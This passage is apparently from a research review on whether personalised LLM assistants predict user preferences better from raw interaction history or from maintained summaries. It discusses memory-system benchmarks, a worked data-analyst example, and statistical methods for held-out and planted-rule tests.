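PersonaMem-v3 covers only a month, while *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates 15 months for each of ten users, with an average of 1,772 events per user in 16 apps. The users never fill in a profile, so a system has to infer their facts, habits and preferences from emails, purchases, searches and similar traces. Their preferences change for reasons. For example, one user with back pain buys home gym equipment in January, starts a strength routine and comes to prefer structured workouts. Xie and colleagues tested five memory systems after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, with GPT-5-mini as the reader.

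They scored stable and changed items separately. For preferences that had just changed, the systems did well at six months, with scores between 70% and 89%, and then diverged:

| System | How it stores a new statement | 6 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Adds it to a graph beside the old one | 88% | 63% |
| Retrieved excerpts | Adds it as a separate passage | 85% | 59% |
| SimpleMem | Merges it with related memories | 89% | 47% |
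| A-Mem | Revises an existing note | 89% | 39% |

Systems that keep old and new statements apart held up better than those that merge them. Xie and colleagues argue that merging blurs the line between old and new as more text accumulates. However, each score might rest on only about 30 changed preferences, because the benchmark's 383 changes are spread over three categories and four intervals. Averaged over the four later checkpoints, the retrieved excerpts did no better than the merging systems, and only HippoRAG2 had a clear lead, with 68% against 56% to 59%.

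Merging also damaged preferences that had not changed. One user preferred in-depth white papers and webinars that they could study at their own pace, but only one email showed this. SimpleMem retrieved the email and led to the right answer at 3, 6 and 9 months. By 12 months, a growing group of records about workshops and cooking had crowded it out. At 15 months, the answer described a "hands-on, experiential" learner and didn't mention white papers. Repeated habits were safer, and A-Mem's score on stable habits rose over the same period because each repetition added a note confirming the habit.

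This is evidence for keeping original statements, but not for giving the reader all of them. Xie and colleagues didn't test a reader with the whole record, which averages 2.2 million tokens per user. The excerpts that did fairly well were a small selection.

### Shorter text, dates or deletion

A maintained record could predict preferences better than the full history because it is shorter, because it shows when each statement was made, or because old statements have been removed. No study here varied these factors one at a time, but the results narrow down the possible explanations.

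Most of RGMem's gain seems to come from selecting a short text. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, accuracy on the latest preference was 34.3% with the full history and 75.5% with RGMem. Tian and colleagues also tested a version that still extracted and retrieved notes but updated everything in the same simple way. It scored 67.9%, so about four fifths of the gain remained without RGMem's update method. In the original PersonaMem tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were also more accurate with five retrieved messages than with a full history of 32,000 tokens. On most question types, the five messages also led to higher accuracy than five facts extracted by Mem0.

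A short summary can still misrepresent a user's current preferences. RGMem normally puts conflicting evidence in a separate part of each topic's description. When Tian and colleagues removed that part in a test on a fifth of the benchmark, accuracy on users' latest preferences fell from 74.1% to 52.6%. In their example, a user has dozens of records of strength training and then switches to gentle exercises after a back injury. A single description reads "heavy fitness" because the old records outnumber the new one. The two-part description keeps the fitness habit and adds the injury as a current limit.

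The timing of updates mattered too. Rewriting the whole profile at fixed intervals gave 49.0% accuracy on all questions, updating after every new observation gave 53.7%, and waiting until three pieces of evidence had accumulated gave 65.3%. But waiting makes the profile lag behind gradual drift. When Tian and colleagues fed the system a slow change starting at turn 763, the profile stayed close to the old one until turn 1,157, even though the new facts were in the store, and then switched within about 70 turns.

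Dated notes don't seem to be enough, because a date shows when the user mentioned a need but not when the need ended. Mem0's notes in PersonaMem-v3 were dated, yet GPT-5.5 scored only 56.9% with them on the question about expired needs and relied on the outdated need in 51.4% of cases, compared with 25.7% with the written memory. It kept bringing up matters such as shipping a car or planning a cruise after the user had finished with them.

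A system also doesn't need to delete old preferences to identify the current one. RGMem keeps the old pattern alongside new evidence and scored highest on the latest preference. Mem0, which can update and delete its notes, came second on that measure but tied for last on how the preference had changed, as expected if the earlier versions had been overwritten or deleted. Removing expired needs may have helped the written memory in PersonaMem-v3, but a system can get the same effect by storing old entries without showing them to the reader.

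Labels such as "superseded" are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. HabitusMem, which uses them, beat the full history on tasks where an assistant places orders and makes bookings. But in their own analysis, Lu and colleagues attribute its gain on questions mainly to training the writer to use the current request, rather than to the labels.

### What an updatable entry needs

An entry that the system can safely update needs a date, a link to the source passage and a link to whatever it replaces. For the analyst, three entries might look like this:

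| Entry | Date | Source | Link or end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| American spelling | Since 3 February | Requests 40–60 | Replaces "British spelling" (requests 1–39) |
| Greyscale charts for the printed report | 2 March | Request 52 | Ends 31 March |
| Job search: do not use | 9 March | Request 55 | Withdraws the entry from request 31 |

The date on each entry lets a summariser put conflicting entries in order. An entry for a temporary need must also give an end date, or at least the event that will end the need. If the analyst never gave an end date, the entry can include a date for the assistant to ask about it.

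The source link guards against losing information in rewriting. Before shortening "never put client names in files", a summariser can reread request 17, and if an earlier rewrite made the instruction too vague, it can restore the original wording. The range of requests also shows how much evidence there is, so a single American spelling in request 40 wouldn't immediately outweigh 39 British ones.

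The link to the replaced entry lets the system show only "American spelling" for an ordinary request and still explain why old reports look different if the analyst asks. A withdrawn entry needs more care, because following its link would bring back information the user wanted left alone. In HabitusMem's training data, a retracted record names the topic but not its content. If the user wants the information erased, the system must also delete the source passage.

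Links between related entries would also help with changes that the user never states. For example, the analyst might switch to American spelling for a client in Boston and later mention that the contract has ended, without mentioning spelling. If the spelling entry is linked to the client, the system can mark the preference as uncertain and ask which spelling to use in the next report.

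## Predicting which will work better for a given user or task

No matter how well a system maintains its entries, someone still has to decide whether to give the reader those entries or the raw history. Most experiments report averages over many users, usually simulated ones, and an average can hide opposite results for different people and tasks. A designer deciding for the analyst can start with the analyst's own record.

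### Signs visible beforehand

| Sign | Points towards | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Many choices contradict the user's default | History, unless the summary states the exceptions | Argument |
| The user's tastes are typical of their background | Summary | One small experiment |
| The history is long and mostly unrelated to the request | Summary or a few excerpts | Experiments |
| The user has fewer than about ten past interactions | History | Argument |
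| The reader is weak | Summary | Experiments |
| The summariser is weak | History | Experiments |
| The new task is unlike past ones | Summary | Experiments with specially trained readers |
| Breaking a constraint would be very costly | A separate list of rules, alongside either | Experiments on lost rules, argument on cost |

The share of contradictory choices is $q$ in the break-even rule, so the case for using it as a predictor comes from algebra, not experiment. The share is easy to misread because contradictory choices can reflect either an exception or a change of preference. In the analyst's history, 8 of 60 choices of length contradict the default, and those 8 are a real exception. For spelling, 21 of 60 choices contradict the majority, but they all come at the end, so they show a change of preference. CUPID comes closest to testing this predictor experimentally, but its contrastive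 histories all have the same number of opposing sessions, so it doesn't test the effect of varying that number.

A designer can gauge how typical a user is by giving a model only the user's background, such as age and occupation, and counting how many of the user's past choices it guesses correctly. If it guesses most of them, a summary probably loses little useful information. The evidence for this is Hayashi and Shin's breakdown of PersonaMem-v2, which has only 30 questions per type of preference.

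The evidence on long histories is firmer. *Less Is Personal* reports tests on LaMP, a benchmark of short personalised tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. Overall quality was highest with five retrieved records per request. The output was worse than with no history on 23.2% of requests with five records and 31.7% with ten. The tests didn't include a written summary, so they support sending less text but don't show that the text should be a summary.

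New or infrequent users often have fewer than ten past interactions, according to *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A history that short fits in any prompt, so summarising it saves almost no space and may turn a single remark into a general trait. The full history may not help much either. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), sparse data may be insufficient for meaningful personalisation through retrieval.

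Several experiments varied only the reader or the summariser. In CUPID, summaries helped the weaker readers most. On DICES, predictions were worse with profiles written by weak summarisers than with no profile. The evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes mainly from readers trained on narrow data. PLUS summaries, for example, beat raw examples on animals absent from the training data, but a general assistant may not share that reader's weakness with unfamiliar examples.

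If every option fits the user's general taste, as in APeB's shopping sessions, the designer should expect little from either form.

For the analyst, the exceptions and the unusual dislike of a charting library favour the history, but a weak reader would favour the summary. The client-name rule needs its own entry either way. No tested formula combines these signs into a forecast, so they are mainly useful for deciding what to test first.

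### Testing on the user's later sessions

The most direct test is to predict choices that the user has already made:

1. Sort the sessions by date and divide them. For the analyst, requests 1–40 could be the history and requests 41–60 the test.
2. Have the summariser write from the first part only. Anyone who adjusts its instructions should also look only at that part.
3. For each later request, record the decision to predict and what the user chose, such as which of two drafts the analyst kept.
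4. Give the same reader each request with no user information, with the summary and with the history.
5. Compare the summary and the history decision by decision.

The designer has to divide the requests by date. If the designer drew the test requests at random, the summariser's input would include some of the American spelling from after request 40, and the summary could "predict" a change that was already in that input. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) also divides each user's data by time, which imitates real use, where the model can draw only on documents that the user created earlier.

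Splitting the analyst's record after request 40 creates a problem because the history then contains 39 requests in British spelling and one in American, while all 20 test requests are in American. If the designer freezes the history and the summary at request 40, the reader will probably get the spelling wrong with either one. A working system would have updated its memory by request 50, so the test should add new requests to the history as they arrive and rewrite the summary as often as the real system would.

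Splitting data by time also mixes preferences that changed with those that stayed the same. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes this criticism of LaMP, where good results on later inputs don't show that personalisation still works when preferences change. Labelling each test decision "changed" or "unchanged" lets the designer score the two groups separately.

A history can also help the reader for reasons unrelated to the user. *Less Is Personal* replaced users' records with other people's records on similar subjects. The increase in the likelihood the reader assigned to the correct output, compared with using no history, fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token. Nearly 60% of the benefit therefore remained with the wrong person's history, presumably because any good example shows the reader what the task is. Adding a fourth condition, with a stranger's history,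 would show whether the raw history beats the summary simply because it contains worked examples.

If the assistant will soon take on a new kind of work, the designer should hold out whole topics as well. To learn how it might handle the analyst's first slide presentation, they could remove every request about charts from the first part and test only on chart requests. This shows how well the analyst's general tastes carry over to a new subject, but not whether the system will get exceptions right, because it removes the evidence for any exceptions about charts.

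The test needs the user's actual choices, and ordinary conversations contain fewer of these than one might expect. If the analyst asked for a shorter answer, the preference is clear, but if they said nothing, they may have liked the answer or just stopped reading. Cases where they said nothing are best left out, even though this makes the test smaller.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the reader is right with the history and wrong with the summary on 15% of decisions, and the reverse on 5%. The history is then 10 points more accurate, but only the 20% of decisions where exactly one form is right help show which is better. McNemar's test, which Salemi and colleagues use to compare accuracies, checks whether one form is right on more of those decisions than chance would explain.

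Let $d$ be the share of decisions on which the two differ and $g$ the true gap between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

decisions. With $d = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, that is about 155. For a gap of 5 points and the same $d$, it is about 625.

The analyst's 20 test requests are far too few. The history and the summary would differ on about four of them, and even if the history were right on all four, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Few users could supply 155 decisions. By Salemi and colleagues' figures, the average user has fewer than 90 past items in five of LaMP's seven tasks, and some of those are needed for the history.

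So the designer has to pool results from similar users, and it is best to define "similar" by signs from the early sessions, such as the share of exceptions or the length of the history. Grouping users by which form worked better for them in the test would make the groups appear to differ even if they didn't. Users may also not fall into natural groups. Sorensen and colleagues' shared profiles, for example, worked well on DICES but poorly on hate speech. One person's decisions also tend to resemble one another, so 155 decisions from eight people are weaker evidence than one decision from each of 155 people.

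Pooling doesn't mean ignoring the individual. A standard method takes a weighted average of the user's own gap and the group's, where the user's result gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}.$$

Here $\tau$ is how much the true gap varies from user to user (as a standard deviation), $s^2$ is the variance of the difference on one decision, and $n$ is the user's number of decisions. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 points. With the figures above, $s^2$ is 0.19, so the analyst's 20 decisions get a weight of about 0.21. If the history led to three more correct answers for the analyst, a gap of 15 points, while the summary was 5 points better for the group, the combined estimate is

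$$0.21 \times 15 - 0.79 \times 5 \approx -0.8.$$

This is practically a tie, although the analyst's own results seemed to favour the history by a wide margin.

### Estimating the break-even rates for the analyst

The break-even rule needs separate estimates of $q$, $h$ and $m$, but the log alone can be used to estimate only $q$. Eight of the 60 requests are about statistics, so the estimate of $q$ is 13%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 24%. If three of the 20 test requests are about statistics, the estimate of $h$ for a reader with the history can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

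But the designer can write more test requests. Suppose they write 140, with these results for a reader that has the raw history:

| Kind of request | Number | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| About a statistical method | 40 | 26 |
| Mentions a statistical term, but needs a short answer | 20 | 6 |
| Other requests that need a short answer | 80 | 1 |

The hit rate $h$ is 26 out of 40, or 65%. Dividing the 7 wrong long answers by 100 gives 7% for $m$, which is too high if lookalike requests, such as renaming a column called `p_value`, make up a larger share of the designer's requests than of the analyst's. If only 4 of the analyst's 52 ordinary requests were lookalikes, the expected number of misapplications among the 52 would be $4 \times 0.30 + 48 \times 0.0125 = 1.8$, so $m$ would be about 3.5%.

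Over 60 requests, using the history instead of the two-clause summary gains $8 \times 0.65 = 5.2$ correct answers and loses 1.8, which raises accuracy from 87% to about 92%.

Since $q$ is uncertain, it helps to solve the rule for the value at which the two forms tie:

$$q^* = \frac{m}{h + m}.$$

With $m = 3.5\%$, the history and the summary tie when $q$ is about 5%. That is below the whole interval for $q$, so the history looks better even if statistics requests are rarer than they have been. With the uncorrected 7%, the tie would be at nearly 10%, which is inside the interval, and the data wouldn't show which is better. The mix of test requests can therefore matter as much as their number.

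This comparison uses a summary that omits the exception. The summariser's actual summary may mention statistics, so the designer should give the reader that summary and test it on the same 140 requests. The designer also has to guess what the analyst would want in each case, so it is worth asking the analyst to check a sample, especially the lookalikes.

### Planted tests for rare constraints

Held-out requests will seldom test the client-name rule. If the rule matters for one request in a hundred, there is an 82% chance that none of the analyst's 20 test requests involves it. With 155 test requests, the chance is still 21%.

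The designer can instead copy the user's history, insert a new rule as a passing remark in one old session, and run the summariser on the copy. The reader then gets an ordinary task that depends on the rule but doesn't mention it. The probes in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* are a good template. Liu and colleagues told the model that wrote their scenarios to work each rule into the conversation, because a rule in a formal list would be too easy to find.

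A planted test can still reveal the rule in the other sessions or the final request. Liu and colleagues had a second model check for this. In the original set of stated rules, it flagged 2 of 180 sessions for revealing the rule and 1 of 20 requests for naming the rule's subject. A test on a real history needs the same check, since the user may have said something similar elsewhere.

The designer should also vary where the rule appears and surround it with remarks on related subjects, since LangMem's notes lost their advantage under those conditions. Each rule needs a matching task where it seems relevant but doesn't apply. Otherwise, a reader that always applies every rule would get a perfect score.

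Small planted tests can only rule out high failure rates. If the reader follows the rule in all of 20 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 60 tests without a failure, the limit is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%. Repeating a test also matters, because results can vary between runs even when the setup is the same. BRIDGE's pass rate on one set of 20 rule scenarios ranged from 35% to 50% over four runs, although Liu and colleagues changed nothing between them.

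### Choosing a form for each request

A system can use different forms for different requests from the same user. On Liu and colleagues' probes, LangMem was best with stated rules and BRIDGE with demonstrated patterns. They calculated that if a router sent every request to the better of the two for that kind of task, the average pass rate would be 82.8%, 13.6 points above LangMem alone.

They then tested whether a model could make that choice by reading the request. Of the 100 requests, 60 depended on a rule and 40 on a pattern. Across three prompt wordings and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, accuracy ranged from 49% to 61%, while always guessing "rule" would have been right 60% of the time.

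The probes make this failure almost inevitable, because Liu and colleagues designed each request not to mention what it depends on, to test whether an assistant uses its memory unprompted. "Add a password-reset endpoint" reads the same whether the history contains a rule about rate limiting or six endpoints in a consistent style. Real requests sometimes contain a clue, such as "do it the way we did last time", so a request-only router might do better in practice. But it would be least reliable with rare constraints, because users don't usually repeat a rule they expect the assistant to remember.

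A router can also use what the system has retrieved. Liu and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. In earlier work, Salemi and colleagues trained two selectors to choose among six options for each input: no history, the most recent items, and four ways of searching for relevant ones. One selector uses only the six resulting prompts, while the other also uses the language model's answer to each.

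For tagging films, the best single option was right 39.6% of the time, the first selector 40.5% and the second 43.0%. The second selector did better on most tasks, but it requires six answers to every request. On tweet paraphrasing, none of the five ways of using the history beat using no history, but the second selector did. None of the options was a written summary, so the results show only that choosing an option for each request can help.

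The controller in *Less Is Personal* adds one record at a time and can stop at any point, including before the first. With the same 9-billion-parameter reader, it got 53.9% of film tags right, compared with 50.3% for Salemi and colleagues' first selector, and it used about a third less text on average over the benchmark. When the researchers forced it to add three more records after it had decided to stop, its score, which penalizes longer text, improved in 9.9% of cases and got worse in 35.9%. *IntPro* (2026) applies a similar idea to inferring a user's intent, and chooses in each context whether to consult the history at all.

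Two systems do include summaries among their options. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Granularity Memory Association and Selection for Long-Term Conversational Agents*, store each conversation as the full session, separate turns, a summary and keywords. For each request, the system measures how closely it matches every stored item and converts the matches within each form into probabilities $p_i$. It then computes their entropy,

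$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low if one item stands out and high if all match about equally. Each form gets a weight proportional to $1/H$.

Suppose there are four conversations, each available as a summary and as a full session. The request matches one summary with probability 0.85 and the other three with 0.05 each, so the entropy for summaries is 0.59. It matches all four full sessions equally, so their entropy is 1.39. With only these two forms, the summaries would get about 70% of the weight. The method needs no training. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) extends it to six forms by adding events and times.

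On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o judged 60.2% of the system's answers correct, compared with 50.6% for the full history. But text that closely matches a request may still lack necessary information. For example, a request to export files for each client may closely match a summary about client reports that omits the rule about names.

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address whether summaries contain enough to answer a given request. Their system, TierMem, stores short summaries with links to the original pages. A router reads the request and the retrieved summaries, then decides whether to answer from them or search the raw log. To train the router, they answered each question both ways and taught it to use the log when only the answer from the log was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

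| Questions | Summaries only | Router | Raw log every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, all | 75.5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| LongMemEval, all | 67.8 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| LongMemEval, preferences | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |

On LoCoMo, the router used the log for 39% of questions. Choosing the same number of questions at random would have given about 80% accuracy, roughly five points lower than the router's. The router used 46% fewer input tokens than searching the log for every question, counting the tokens it read to make its choices.

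The preference questions are the closest to the analyst's case, and there the router gained nothing over the summaries. LongMemEval has only 30 of them, so the gap to the raw log is just two questions. Still, the result fits the kind of mistake the router makes. In one analysis of 378 LoCoMo questions that the summaries got wrong, it wrongly relied on the summaries for 96. (A second count in the paper gives 148 out of 431.)

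A router like this can detect a gap when the question asks for something the summary lacks. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, someone asks which books Joanna recommended, and the summaries mention a fantasy series but no title. But the analyst's export request asks for one file per client, and nothing in it or the summary suggests that a rule is missing.

One solution is to store each rule with the situations that should trigger it. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) describes RootMem, a system that does this. It combines scattered facts into rules, keeps the supporting evidence, and uses a language model to activate the rules relevant to each request. In the paper's example, one record shows that a user often works in a studio and another shows that the user's cat stays there. A request for the studio could then activate a rule about the cat, even though the user doesn't mention it.

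The system could also draft one answer from the summary and another from the history. If the drafts agree on everything that matters, it can send either. If only one leaves the client names out of the files, the system can look up the reason or ask the analyst. This takes at least as much computation as always using the history, so it makes sense mainly for actions that are hard to undo.

Searching the raw record doesn't work best for every request either. *PersonaTrail* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that act on websites using a person's browsing history. On requests that refer back to a particular episode, the agent did worse with raw sessions than with a structured memory, even when it was given exactly the right sessions.

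None of these methods has been validated for predicting whether raw history or a summary will work better for an individual user. Their tests average over many users and mostly measure how well a system recalls facts or completes short tasks. So a designer who adopts one of these methods should include it as another condition in the held-out test.

### From synthetic users to real ones

Pooled results often come from simulated users, because they are cheap and the right answers are known. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined how well such results apply to real people in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They compared real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of assistant chats, with three synthetic datasets, including CUPID and PrefEval.

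A model extracted statements about each user, such as "prefers bullet points", and human annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. At least 22% of the statements from real conversations were problematic. Over half of the doubtful statements were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. In others, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as by crediting someone with the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

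The models also had trouble identifying which statements mattered for a new request. Annotators marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The five models' labels matched each other more closely than they matched people's, so using several models to check each other would not have revealed the problem. Ranking statements by their similarity to the request worked even worse.

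Finally, the models wrote personalised replies using only statements that the annotators had considered relevant. The annotators judged 54.6% of these replies no better than generic ones. Models acting as judges gave higher ratings, and several of the open models rated replies higher just for mentioning a fact about the user. This is a good reason to score the held-out test on what users chose instead of asking a model which reply they would like.

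The annotators were not the users themselves, so they may have missed preferences that the users would recognise. The sample is also selective. Zhang and colleagues kept only English conversations and removed automated accounts and people with fewer than three conversations or 15 turns, which left 16,573 of 98,334 WildChat users. The easiest users to study are therefore those with the longest records, for whom the choice between history and summary matters most.

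The study didn't test readers with raw histories, so it can't show whether synthetic users make summaries look better than they are. The extraction errors suggest that they do, since a reader with only the summary can't check a false statement against the original conversation. But a reader with the raw history could draw the same wrong conclusion from the cover letter, and would have more irrelevant text to sort through.

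At least some of the errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to flag unsupported statements, which the original model then revised or removed. In a trial with 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. If a designer rejects summaries after testing them only without such a check, the problem may be a weak summariser rather than summaries in general.
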